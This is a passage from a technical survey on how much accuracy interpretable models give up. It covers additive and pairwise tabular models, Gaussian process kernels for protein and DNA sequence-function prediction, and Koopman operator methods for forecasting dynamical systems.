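R² is the share of the label's variance that a model explains, and the adjustment lowers it slightly for each input used. The averages in the last column combine Gerber and Lloyd's results for four groups of datasets. XGBoost had the highest score on 16 datasets, more than any other model in the table, but only the third-best average rank.

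The top six are statistically tied because their average ranks differ by less than 1.4, the threshold in this test, but they are not necessarily equally accurate. The polynomial model is easier to read than the Gaussian bumps, but it explains about 0.03 less of the variance than they or XGBoost do. On the largest dataset, with 580,000 taxi trips, the polynomial model's R² was 0.40 and XGBoost's was 0.58. The EBM result is probably too low, because Gerber and Lloyd turned off its interactions to save time.

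The polynomial model's predictions were the most stable among the six leading models. When Gerber and Lloyd refitted each model on 100 random resamples of the training data, the polynomial model's predictions changed by a median of 1.1% of the range of the labels, compared with 3.0% for XGBoost.

The ninth model, TabPFN, was the most accurate on 42 of the 54 datasets it could handle. In the three groups of datasets where it had complete results, its average R² was 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the best other model's. Comparing readable models only with tree ensembles therefore understates the accuracy gap between them and the best opaque models. TabPFN was also far slower, taking more than a second to predict 1,000 rows, while all but one of the other models took less than a hundredth of a second.

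### What it costs to stop at pairs

EBM and many additive kernel models leave out interactions of three or more inputs. Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, measured what this omission costs. Their method, MJBoost, adds up many units of the form

g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … )

where g and every φ are smooth curves learned from the data. One unit can combine up to 12 inputs. The product x₁x₂, for example, needs two units, because it equals ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

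This form makes the functional ANOVA easy to compute. Finding the main effect of x₁ requires averaging over all the other inputs, but they enter the unit only through the sum of their φ values, so only the distribution of that sum is needed. The result is exact apart from a small rounding error. Like the orthogonal additive kernel, the method averages as if the inputs were independent.

On 35 regression datasets, MJBoost had significantly lower error than EBM on 21 and higher error on two. Whether it beat LightGBM depends on how the results are averaged. MJBoost's error was 13% lower by geometric mean, mostly because of a few very large wins, but LightGBM had the better average rank (1.49, against 1.80 for MJBoost and 2.71 for EBM). Cheon and colleagues tuned LightGBM and used MJBoost's automatic cross-validation to choose its settings, but ran EBM with its defaults.

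Main effects and pairs accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variance of MJBoost's predictions. Dropping everything else raised the test error by a median of 4.1%, but on four datasets it more than tripled the error. On one of them, a dataset for predicting the frame rate of video games, the error became about twenty times as large.

Dropping terms from a trained model overstates the loss of accuracy from using a simpler model, because the remaining terms are not refitted. On aircraft wing noise data, removing the higher-order terms raised the full model's error from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels, while an EBM trained from the start with only single-variable and pairwise terms had an error of 1.55. Cheon and colleagues ran a fairer test on seven datasets by restricting the model before training. The table gives the increase in error for six of them.

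| Dataset | Curves only | At most two inputs per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Power plant output | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| California housing | 23.1% | 5.1% |
| Concrete strength | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| Building energy use | 214.5% | 31.6% |
| Wing noise | 248.0% | 64.7% |

On the seventh dataset, about diabetes, neither restriction made much difference. Of these benchmarks, this comparison comes closest to isolating the loss in accuracy, because only the model's structure changes. Allowing pairwise interactions recovers most of the accuracy that a purely additive model loses. The remaining gap is 5% or less on five of the seven datasets and large on the other two, which both concern physical systems. Cheon and colleagues designed MJBoost using these same datasets, which may slightly favour the full version.

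The concrete data also show that a share of variance is a poor guide to accuracy. Lu and colleagues' orthogonal additive kernel attributed 97% of the variance on a concrete dataset to main effects, yet here a model with only main effects has a 30% larger error. Both results can hold because, when a model already predicts well, 3% of the variance can be large compared with its remaining error.

The loss in accuracy was much smaller in classification. On 32 two-class datasets, the average AUC was 0.893 for MJBoost, 0.895 for EBM and 0.894 for tuned LightGBM. LightGBM had a slightly better average rank for the quality of its predicted probabilities, but the differences among the three were not significant. Together with the TabArena scores and Billa and colleagues' overlapping classifiers, these results suggest that limiting a model to single-feature curves and pairwise interactions usually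 reduces accuracy only slightly on two-class problems, and that the larger losses occur in regression.

### Choosing interactions with a foundation model

A readable model can include only a few interactions, so the choice matters. EBM normally chooses pairs with a quick search called FAST. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN instead. Its method, TabDistill, applies TabPFN to the dataset, then takes a number of cases, hides different combinations of each one's inputs, and records how the prediction changes. This reveals groups of two or three inputs that act together. The groups that appear most often go into an EBM, which learns the shape of each group's effect from the data.

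The final model is still interpretable by construction, because TabPFN plays no part in its predictions. A reader can see exactly how each interaction affects the output, but the reason for including it comes from a post hoc analysis of an opaque model.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing one to eight interactions on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs. TabDistill ranked better than FAST on average, at 3.5 versus 4.6 in regression and 3.1 versus 3.8 in classification. The choice of method mattered most when the model could include only a few interactions. Jia and colleagues report these comparisons mainly as ranks, so the gain in accuracy may be small.

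In a comparison of six models on small regression datasets, ranked by accuracy, a readable EBM with four interactions from TabDistill had an average rank of 2.4 (lower is better). It was ahead of XGBoost's boosted trees at 3.3 but behind TabPFN, the foundation model that had helped to choose its terms, at 1.6.

The selected interactions were not very stable. When Jia and colleagues chose eight interactions from 400 samples instead of 500, 75% of TabDistill's choices stayed the same, compared with 60% of FAST's. Anyone who treats the selected interactions as findings about the data could therefore reach different conclusions from a slightly smaller sample.

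## Field tests: predicting what biological sequences do

On most tabular datasets, models limited to pairwise interactions lose little accuracy. Biological sequences are a harder test, because the effect of changing one letter can depend on many others. The letters of a DNA or RNA sequence are drawn from four nucleotides, and those of a protein from 20 amino acids. The task is to predict a measured property from the sequence, such as how strongly a protein binds its target. One experiment can now measure tens or hundreds of thousands of variants, but 28 positions in a protein allow about 2.7 × 10³⁶ sequences, so a model has to predict the rest.

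### Epistasis

Biologists use the term epistasis for the dependence of a mutation's effect on the other mutations present. Take two mutations, a to A and b to B, and let f be the measured property. Zhou and McCandlish (2020), in *Minimum epistasis interpolation for sequence-function relationships*, start from the classical measure

ε = (f_AB − f_aB) − (f_Ab − f_ab)

which is the effect of the first mutation in the presence of the second, minus its effect alone. Suppose the original sequence scores 1.0, the single mutants score 0.8 and 0.7, and the double mutant scores 0.1. The first mutation lowers the score by 0.2 alone and by 0.6 alongside the second, so ε is −0.4. An additive model based on the first three sequences would predict 0.5 for the double mutant.

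A pairwise model gives each pair of mutations its own ε but assumes that the rest of the sequence never changes it. Zhou, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes*, point out that, as a result, the model's average prediction must follow a quadratic curve in the number of mutations, whichever sequence one counts from. It therefore cannot represent a property that collapses after one or two mutations and then stays flat.

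### Minimum epistasis interpolation

Zhou and McCandlish wanted to allow interactions among any number of positions without estimating a coefficient for each interaction. Their method keeps every measured value and fills in the missing ones to minimize the average of ε² over every group of four sequences like the one above. Four protein positions give about 87 million such groups, but finding the minimum only requires solving a set of linear equations. In kernel form, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of measured sequences instead of the number of possible ones.

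The solution has a simple property. Let d₁ be the average value of all sequences one change away from an unmeasured sequence, and let d₂ be the average of those two changes away. The prediction is then

d₁ + (d₁ − d₂)

If d₁ is 0.8 and d₂ is 0.5, the prediction is 1.1, because the average rises by 0.3 from the outer ring of sequences to the inner one and the model adds the same rise for the last step. Some of the neighbours are also unmeasured, so the method must solve for all the missing values together.

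The model is close to additive where data are sparse and becomes more complex where they are dense. On a simulated binding site with 16 positions, its predictions were almost additive when it was trained on 1% of the sequences, and they followed the true curve more closely as that percentage rose. On binding data for 1,121 transcription factors (proteins that control which genes are active), it predicted better than low-order regression in the vast majority of cases.

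The same idea can define a Gaussian process. *gpmap-tools*, the software described in *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps*, includes a prior that assigns lower probability to functions with a larger average ε² and does not penalize additive effects. This prior treats all mutations alike, although some change the effects of other mutations far more than others do.

### A decay factor for each position

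Zhou and colleagues built kernels that let mutations differ in this respect. Their simplest new kernel, the connectedness model, scores the similarity of two sequences as

k(x, x') = σ² × the product of (1 − δₚ) over all positions p where x and x' differ

The decay factor δₚ describes how much a mutation at position p changes the effects of other mutations. If two sequences differ only at p, then under the prior the effects of any mutation elsewhere in the two sequences have a correlation of 1 − δₚ. A factor of 0.1 means that a mutation at p hardly changes what other mutations do, and a factor of 0.9 means that their effects after it are almost unpredictable from their effects before it.

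Two further kernels add detail. The Jenga model gives each letter at each position its own factor, and replacing letter a with letter a' multiplies the correlation by (1 − δₐ)(1 − δₐ'). The general product model gives every pair of letters at each position its own factor, so it can treat two letters as interchangeable even if replacing either with a third has a large effect. For 28 protein positions, the first kernel has 28 adjustable settings, the Jenga model has 562 and the general product model has 5,322.

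The software selects the factors that make the measured data most probable, averaged over all the functions the prior allows. An earlier method by the same group could handle at most about 10 million possible sequences, equivalent to five protein positions. The new method never lists the possible sequences. It solves the usual kernel equations iteratively on graphics processors, so it can handle up to about a million measurements.

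### Accuracy on four datasets

GB1 is part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies, and its dataset covers nearly all 160,000 possible variants at four positions. The SMN1 data measure how well cells splice an RNA (cut unneeded stretches out of it) when eight nucleotides at a splice site vary. The yeast data give the growth of almost 20,000 strains exposed to lithium, each described by 83 locations in its genome. The table shows the approximate R² on held-out sequences for models trained on large datasets.

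| Dataset | Additive | Pairwise | Kernel with equal decay everywhere | Gain from separate decay factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Over 0.80 | Small gain from each added level of detail |
| SMN1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | Over 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Yeast | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On SMN1, a model with no interactions beyond pairs misses almost half of the variance that a kernel can explain. The global epistasis model simplifies differently, by passing an additive score through one curve. It reached about 0.6 on SMN1 and slightly over 0.65 on GB1.

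Separate decay factors make the kernel more informative and more accurate. Only the kernel changes in this comparison, so it is good evidence that this kind of readable structure does not reduce accuracy relative to a plainer kernel. The yeast result also suggests that the gain comes from interactions, because the additive model already has an effect for each location and ample data to estimate it, yet reaches only 0.69.

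The fourth dataset has 42,328 variants of 28 positions in the shell of AAV2, a virus used in gene therapy. When trained on more than 30% of the data, the Jenga and general product models were the most accurate kernels. With less training data, the simpler kernels did better, as expected when thousands of settings must be estimated from few examples.

Zhou and colleagues do not include a deep network in their main comparisons, although they note in their introduction that such networks often predict better than traditional regression. Their results therefore show a clear gain over simple readable models, but not how much accuracy the method gives up relative to deep networks.

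### What the decay factors revealed

On GB1, the fitted factors for positions 39, 40, 41 and 54 were 0.23, 0.08, 0.54 and 0.38. Two variants that differ at positions 41 and 54 have a prior correlation of (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.38), or about 0.29. The three largest factors are at positions 39, 41 and 54, where earlier work had found that the amino acids compete for space. In the general product model, three amino acids with ring-shaped side chains were also largely interchangeable at position 54, a pattern the Jenga model cannot represent.

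In the Jenga model of AAV2, the large factor at position 569 was due to one amino acid, asparagine. Every measured variant without it was non-functional, so other mutations could not reduce function further. The factors also highlighted positively charged amino acids in a loop of the shell, which led Zhou and colleagues to guess that the loop's total charge mattered. They checked this against the raw data, which could have contradicted it, and found that variants functioned only if the net charge was between −4 and +2.

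In yeast, the location with the largest factor, 0.43, was near ENA1, a gene for a pump that removes lithium from the cell. The effects of three other locations changed substantially with the version of ENA1 present. One was near HAL9, a known regulator of ENA1. Another was near MKT1, and its interaction with ENA1 had apparently not been reported before.

A decay factor combines a mutation's average effect with its interactions. Under the connectedness prior, a factor of zero would mean that the position has no effect, and a larger factor raises the position's main effect and its interactions in the same proportion. If all amino acids are equally likely, the GB1 factors imply that interactions account for about 54% of the variance involving position 41, but 76% of the variance involving position 40, which has the smallest factor. Position 41 has more total epistasis only because its overall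 effect is larger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their kernels build in the assumption that mutations with large effects also tend to interact strongly.

The factors also do not show whether a mutation is harmful or which mutations it interacts with. To find out, Zhou and colleagues had to compute a mutation's predicted effect and its uncertainty in several chosen sequences, then compare the results. The fitted function can also contain patterns that the factors do not describe. One can split that function into contributions from letters and groups of letters, but many splits give the same predictions. Choosing one is called gauge fixing in this field, and *On learning functions over biological sequence space* (Petti, Martí-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) relates the choice to Gaussian process priors.

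The journal eLife published reviews alongside *Learning sequence-function relationships with scalable, interpretable Gaussian processes*. One reviewer objected that the models had not been tested on simulated data with a known answer, so it was unclear whether the explanations were right. Another noted that the paper did not measure the quality of the predicted uncertainties, which are a main reason for using a Gaussian process.

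### xGPR: kernels against deep networks

An earlier paper, *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning* (Parkinson and Wang, 2023), did compare kernels with deep networks. It introduced xGPR, a software library that approximates a Gaussian process with random features. The library converts each input x into a list of several thousand numbers z(x), chosen so that the inner product of z(x) and z(x') is close to k(x, x'). Ridge regression on these numbers avoids the large kernel matrix, so computation grows in proportion to the number of examples.

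One of its kernels compares every window of nine letters in one sequence with every window in the other and adds up the similarities. Two proteins of 250 amino acids have 242 windows each, which makes 58,564 pairs. With random features, the software can add up the features of each protein's windows, then take a single inner product of the two totals. A second kernel scores how well each sequence's best-matching window fits each of many random patterns, then compares the two sets of scores.

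Parkinson and Wang used 17 benchmarks, 11 on proteins and six on small molecules. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values on the protein benchmarks. Two columns show models trained on the sequence letters alone. Another shows fine-tuned protein language models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of natural proteins. The last shows xGPR with embeddings from one such model. Each xGPR score is the best of up to four versions.

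| Test | Convolutional network, letters | xGPR, letters | Best language model | xGPR, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, diverse proteins | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Heat tolerance, 13 species | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Heat tolerance, human proteins | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| AAV, trained on designed variants | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AAV, trained on random variants | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
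| AAV, trained on one mutation | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| AAV, trained on two mutations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| AAV, trained on seven mutations | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fluorescence | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GB1, trained on two mutations | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GB1, trained on three mutations | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Using only the sequence letters as input, xGPR beat the convolutional network on eight benchmarks and tied on one. Using embeddings, it beat the best language model on six and tied on one. The scores for the convolutional network and the language models came from earlier papers. Choosing the best xGPR version by its test score favours xGPR slightly, but several of its wins are too large for this to explain.

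xGPR and the networks were more evenly matched on small molecules. In all six tests, the models predicted energies and heat properties that had been computed from quantum mechanics. xGPR had the lowest error on two of the tests. On the three most similar energy measures, its error was about 0.16 kcal/mol, compared with about 0.14 for the best network. The computed values are often accurate only to 2 or 3 kcal/mol, so this difference matters little in practice.

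xGPR also estimated its own uncertainty much better. On five protein benchmarks, its calibration error was between 2 and 17 times lower than that of the best method for networks. In a simulated search of the GB1 data, the model chose which variants to measure next by combining its prediction with its uncertainty. In 30 of 50 runs, it found the best variant among roughly 150,000 after 864 measurements.

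### What a user can read in xGPR

Parkinson and Wang call xGPR more interpretable because a user knows how it measures similarity and can retrieve the most similar training examples. A very similar example can have a small coefficient, so these are not always the examples that contributed most to a prediction, though Parkinson and Wang describe them that way. They note that a user can calculate exact contributions, but only for up to about 5,000 examples. To learn which sequence positions matter, a user needs SHAP or LIME, as with a neural network.

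The explanation is also weaker for the version that uses embeddings. The letter version treats two sequences as similar if they share windows of similar letters, while the embedding version relies on a language model having placed them close together, for reasons the kernel does not show. On heat tolerance across species, switching from letters to embeddings raised the score from 0.37 to 0.65, so keeping the more readable version would mean losing accuracy. On AAV with single-mutation training data, the two versions were almost equally accurate, so a user could choose letters for their readability.

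### Later comparisons with protein language models

Gaussian processes have remained competitive since xGPR, but many of the strongest ones rely on pretrained networks. *Kermut* (2024) combined several measures of similarity between mutations, using signals from pretrained sequence and structure models. It outperformed recent deep learning methods on the supervised part of ProteinGym, a large collection of mutation experiments. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) introduced a language model and applied a Gaussian process to its features for supervised prediction. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of AI agents extended Kermut to a combination of three Gaussian processes. The agents chose all the settings on one coronavirus dataset and applied them unchanged to other proteins.

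These kernels are partly interpretable. The structure kernel in *AutoScientists*, for example, compares two mutated positions by the probabilities that a pretrained network assigns to each amino acid at those positions. A biologist can understand the idea that two positions are similar if they tolerate the same amino acids. But the network that produces the probabilities is opaque, and the model also uses features from other networks.

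Kernels on the letters also have advantages in some settings. *Bayesian Optimization for Protein Sequence Design* found that Gaussian processes with sequence kernels were competitive with large language models over several rounds of design, while using a fraction of the computation. In 2026, *Flexible Kernels for Protein Property Prediction* reported that kernels based on substitution matrices frequently outperformed models that use embeddings when measurements were scarce. A substitution matrix scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution, so a biologist can inspect it directly. The kernels can also learn a version of the matrix that accounts for the protein's structure.

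### Convolutional motif kernel networks

*Convolutional Motif Kernel Networks* (Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer, 2021) puts the kernel inside a network. The similarity of two motifs, or short patterns, is close to 1 only if they have similar letters and occur at similar positions. The network's first layer compares every part of the input with learned reference motifs, each with its own position. All later layers are linear, so the output is a weighted sum of these similarities.

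Ditz and colleagues planted one motif near position 20 in half of 1,000 artificial DNA sequences and another near position 80 in the rest. Their network recovered both motifs and their approximate locations. The team then predicted whether HIV variants resist particular drugs, and included a control in which an ordinary convolutional layer replaced the kernel layer. The table shows mean accuracy, with standard deviations mostly between 0.03 and 0.06.

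| Drug class | Motif kernel network | Ordinary convolution | Kernel support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protease inhibitors | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Nucleoside inhibitors | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Non-nucleoside inhibitors | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The differences are within the noise, but the readable layer did not make the network less accurate. On two splice-site benchmarks, the network matched older methods at ranking true sites above false ones. On the harder benchmark, it scored 0.65 on a measure that emphasises rare true sites, while the best older methods scored 0.32 and 0.42. The older methods' scores came from earlier papers, so this comparison is less reliable than the matched control.

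For each drug class, seven to nine of the ten most important positions were known sites of resistance mutations. The explanations also showed that, for one drug, the network wrongly treated asparagine at position 88, the normal amino acid there, as a sign of resistance. A specialist could notice this error and discount it.

Still, the published importance scores only summarize the model. They average only the positive weights, so they leave out evidence against a class. Because all the later layers are linear, one could instead calculate each position's exact contribution to the output.

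### Why these data may suit kernels

A fixed kernel does badly when its inputs need to be transformed before they can be compared meaningfully, as pixels often do. Variants of one protein have aligned positions and a known alphabet, so counting the differences between them is already a reasonable measure of similarity. A decay factor for each position lets the kernel learn which differences matter. But a suitable alphabet is not enough. Amin, Marks and Weinstein (2025), in *Biological Sequence Kernels with Guaranteed Flexibility*, show that popular sequence kernels can fail severely at learning some functions, and develop modified kernels with guarantees.

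Language models did much better than kernels on letters at predicting heat tolerance, where the proteins' positions do not line up. Proteins from different families share few similar windows, so a kernel on letters has little to compare. Language models learn from natural proteins which different-looking sequences behave alike.

Dense mutation libraries help as well. Each GB1 variant has 76 neighbours that differ by one amino acid. If a model trains on half of the library, a randomly chosen test variant has about 38 neighbours in the training set, so predicting it is mostly interpolation. Some of ProteinGym's supervised tests also split the variants at random. The FLIP benchmark instead uses sequences with few mutations for training and sequences with more for testing, a split that *Exploring Large Protein Language Models in Constrained Evaluation Scenarios* (2025) describes as important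 for real applications.

In FLIP's AAV results, no model consistently wins on such tests. When trained on single mutations, xGPR on letters scored far higher than the convolutional network (0.79 to 0.48), but when trained on two mutations, it scored lower (0.67 to 0.74). *FLIP2* adds seven datasets, including enzymes and light-sensitive proteins, and reports that machine learning methods in general remain sensitive to differences between training and test data.

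Far from the data, the choice of kernel largely determines the prediction. With a decay factor of 0.2 at every position, two sequences that differ at ten positions have a similarity of only about 0.11, and a model with a zero-mean prior predicts a value close to zero for a sequence that far from all its examples. Minimum epistasis interpolation would instead add up the mutations' effects. An engineer looking for a protein better than any yet measured may prefer the additive prediction, but it can be badly wrong if the mutations interact.

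## Field tests: forecasting dynamical systems

One spectral approach to forecasting the next states of a dynamical system uses the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system in linear terms by following functions of its state instead of the state itself.

### The Koopman operator

Suppose that a rule F turns each state s into the next state, F(s). Let g be any function of the state, such as a temperature or its square. The Koopman operator K turns g into the function that gives its value one step later:

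(Kg)(s) = g(F(s))

*Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) explains that K is linear even if F is not, because the next value of g + h is the next value of g plus the next value of h. The difficulty is that K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

Some systems need only a few of these functions. Take

x' = 0.9x

y' = 0.5y + cx²

where x' and y' are the next values of x and y. The second rule is nonlinear. But if we also track x², its next value is (0.9x)², or 0.81x², so all three quantities evolve linearly. The matrix that advances x, y and x² has eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81.

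Each step multiplies an eigenfunction of K by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. Here x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9. Mezić and colleagues prove that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs, so x² has eigenvalue 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If c is 0.31, the third eigenfunction is y − x², with eigenvalue 0.5, because one step turns it into 0.5y + 0.31x² − 0.81x² = 0.5(y − x²). The function y alone is not an eigenfunction, because its next value also depends on x².

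This gives a formula for any number of steps. Starting from x = 2 and y = 1, the value of y after n steps is

4 × 0.81ⁿ − 3 × 0.5ⁿ

The negative term shrinks faster, so y rises to about 1.87 after two steps and then decays towards zero. Such a sum is a Koopman mode decomposition. Each term combines an eigenvalue, the starting value of its eigenfunction and a coefficient (the mode) for the quantity we want to forecast.

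Eigenvalues can also be complex, and then the component oscillates. The eigenvalue's magnitude gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle gives the share of a cycle completed per step. In monthly data, a pair of eigenvalues with magnitude 0.98 and angles of ±30 degrees describes a yearly cycle that loses about 22% of its amplitude each year.

### Extended dynamic mode decomposition

In practice, F is unknown and analysts have only recorded states. The usual method is extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD):

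1. Collect pairs of states that are one step apart.
2. Choose a set of functions, called a dictionary, and evaluate them at both states of every pair.
3. Use least squares to find the matrix that best turns the first values into the second.
4. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Each eigenvector lists the weights of an approximate eigenfunction on the dictionary.
5. To forecast n steps ahead, apply the matrix n times to the current dictionary values and read off the quantities of interest.

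EDMD recovers all three eigenvalues exactly when the example's data are noise-free and the dictionary is x, y and x². Ordinary dynamic mode decomposition, the older method, uses only the measured quantities as its dictionary. If there is just one measured quantity, analysts often add its recent past values.

Dictionaries become very large when a system has many variables. For example, there are about 97 million monomials up to degree 5 in 100 variables. Kernel EDMD avoids this by using one function k(·, xᵢ) for each recorded state xᵢ. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) sets out the steps. The analyst computes one matrix of similarities between all recorded states, and another of similarities between the recorded states and their successors. The analyst then finds the eigenvectors of the first matrix and keeps the r with the largest eigenvalues as coordinates.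 Expressing the second matrix in these coordinates gives an r × r matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the operator.

Each eigenfunction is then a sum with one term per recorded state, so it is as hard to interpret as a kernel ridge regression model. Its eigenvalue, if genuine, can still be read as a rate.

### False and missing components

The example worked because its dictionary was invariant, meaning that the next value of every dictionary function was a weighted sum of dictionary functions. For x' = 0.9x − 0.1x², the next value of x² involves x³ and x⁴, whose next values involve still higher powers, so no finite list of powers that includes x is invariant. Conradie, Boullé and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* that useful invariant dictionaries are "exceedingly rare" in practice.

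Without invariance, EDMD can return eigenvalues that do not belong to the system. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole part. Let the dictionary contain only cos(2πx). After one step this function becomes cos(4πx), which is uncorrelated with cos(2πx) if the states are evenly spread. Least squares therefore gives an eigenvalue of 0, as if the pattern had vanished, although it continues at full strength as cos(4πx), which is not in the dictionary.

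A larger dictionary does not always solve this. Conradie and colleagues explain that, under standard conditions, the predicted evolution of each function converges to the true one as the data and the dictionary grow, but the eigenvalues may not converge. False eigenvalues can persist and true ones can be missing, so good forecasts do not prove that the eigenvalues are right.

A separate check uses the relative residual. For a candidate eigenvalue λ and eigenfunction g, it is the square root of

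average of |g(x') − λg(x)|² / average of |g(x)|²

where x' is now the state after x. In the doubling example the residual is 1, so the error is as large as the function itself. The check also catches subtler faults. Fit the earlier system with only x and y in the dictionary, and let their recorded values be independent standard normal variables. EDMD then finds the correct eigenvalue 0.5 but assigns it to y instead of y − x². The residual is 0.31 × √3, or about 0.54, while for y − x² it would be 0.

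The method in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) calculates this number for every component and discards components for which it exceeds a chosen tolerance. It needs no data beyond what EDMD uses. A small residual also limits the forecast error. If the operator never enlarges a function, a component with residual 0.01 is off by at most 10% of its size after ten steps, but after a hundred steps the bound is useless. The residual can't reveal components that the dictionary has missed. To detect these, Conradie and colleagues measure the angles between the space of dictionary functions and the space of their next values. All the angles are zero for an invariant dictionary, and in the doubling example the angle is 90 degrees.

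Some systems cannot be decomposed into a short list of components. A pendulum that swings 90 degrees to each side takes about 18% longer per swing than one that barely moves, and every energy in between has its own frequency, so the pendulum has a continuous spectrum. Chaotic systems often have continuous spectra too. *KoopGen* (Su, Shu and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems dominated by a continuous spectrum generally have no useful finite invariant set of functions, although EDMD still returns a finite list of eigenvalues.

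### Reading an X-ray binary

In an X-ray binary, a neutron star or black hole pulls gas from a companion star, and the gas gives off X-rays. In *Learning and Predicting the Nonlinear Variability of X-ray Binaries*, Miao, Shang and colleagues (2026) applied EDMD to one such binary, 4U 1705-44, whose brightness switches irregularly between a low and a high state. Almost 30 years of satellite data contain more than 50 large transitions.

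The dictionary consisted of the 50 most recent brightness values. The slowest eigenfunction was negative in the low state and positive in the high state. In data after the training period, it changed sign days to weeks before the brightness left its usual range. An observer could therefore monitor this one value to decide when to point other telescopes at the system to catch a transition. With only five past values in the dictionary, the eigenfunction gave many false alarms.

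Another dictionary worked well for forecasting the brightness itself. Its 210 functions were the last 30 values and three sines and three cosines of each. Forecasts two to eight days ahead were much better from the midpoint of a transition than from the start of a rapid one, where the curve bends most. Miao and colleagues also made 20 forecasts from slightly different starting values, and the spread of the forecasts agreed well with the actual errors.

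The researchers concede that their simple method "might not outperform other state-of-the-art techniques" at forecasting, and they did not compare it with a recurrent network or other deep model. The study therefore cannot show how much the readable structure reduces accuracy. It does show that the readable version and the forecasting version can differ even within one simple method. Cross-validation selects the dictionary with the lowest forecast error, which need not be the one with the most useful eigenfunctions.

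The early warning needs further testing. Miao and colleagues filled gaps in the data with a Gaussian process that uses both earlier and later observations. For the brightness forecasts, they smoothed only the data available at the time, but they do not describe this precaution for the eigenfunction, so some of the eigenfunction's lead time may come from the smoothing. They also leave residual checks to future work and warn that a chaotically switching system may have a partly continuous spectrum.

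### Learned coordinates

A neural network can learn the functions instead of taking them from a dictionary. In a Koopman autoencoder, an encoder network turns the state into a list of numbers, a matrix advances the list by one step, and a decoder network turns the result back into a state. The linear step is as transparent as in EDMD, and the matrix's eigenvalues still give rates and frequencies. But where an eigenvector on the dictionary x, y and x² gives a formula such as y − x², one on the encoder's outputs gives a weighted sum of quantities that may have no plain meaning. Finding out what these quantities respond to requires plots or other post hoc methods.

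The eigenvalues may not be trustworthy either. *Principled Koopman Representations with Kalman Inference for Efficient Time-Series Prediction* (2026) argues that some deep forecasters said to construct a Koopman space use loosely defined coordinates and do not follow the theory rigorously.

*Learning the Koopman Operator Using Attention Free Transformers* (Nagdi, Nikolados and colleagues, 2026) compared Koopman autoencoders with a GRU (a recurrent network) and a transformer. The three simulated test systems were an undamped Duffing oscillator, which moves within or between two wells; the repressilator, a ring of three genes that suppress one another; and IRMA, a five-gene circuit in yeast. All the models had the same autoencoder structure and training schedule.

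They also tested two additions to the plain Koopman autoencoder. A memory block blends the last ten encoded states before each linear step. Re-encoding decodes the state and encodes it again when the forecast appears to drift. The table shows the mean squared error at 1,000 steps. The GRU and transformer received 50 observed steps as context, while the Koopman models started from a single state.

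| System | GRU | Transformer | Plain Koopman | With memory | With memory and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.195 | 0.202 |
| Repressilator | 0.0092 | 0.0085 | 0.0077 | 0.0005 | 0.0062 |
| IRMA | 0.0004 | 0.0251 | 10.18 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

The extended models did best, but only the plain autoencoder's forecasts follow directly from the eigenvalues of one matrix. The memory block applies a nonlinear function before every step, so an eigenvalue of 0.9 no longer means that a component shrinks by 10% per step. The plain version was about as accurate as the general-purpose networks on two systems and much worse than the GRU on the third. The IRMA figure comes from one run that went badly wrong, but the average error over several runs was 0.03, still far above the GRU's. On these systems, the gains over general-purpose networks came mostly from parts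 that make the model harder to interpret.

Nagdi and colleagues found the same trade-off in the linear step. A full matrix gave the most accurate forecasts, while diagonal and banded matrices, which are easier to interpret, gave less accurate ones.

Su and colleagues' KoopGen handles continuous spectra by letting the matrix change with the state. It mixes learned components that conserve energy with others that make patterns grow or decay, and a small network sets the proportions at each step. On simulations of a pendulum and three chaotic systems, it had lower errors than two other neural Koopman models in forecasts of up to 50 steps. The comparison included no GRU or transformer and no real data. Because the matrix varies, its eigenvalues describe only the current step, much as TICL³'s linear formula applies to only one case.

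Some of the learned functions have a clear physical counterpart, such as the pendulum eigenfunction whose size followed the energy. Other interpretations are less certain. KoopGen learned two rotations in opposite directions, which Su and colleagues connect with the pendulum's back-and-forth motion. But a swinging pendulum always circulates in the same direction in a plot of position against velocity, so the opposite rotations seem to be a property of the learned coordinates rather than the pendulum.

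### SKOLR and a plain linear forecaster

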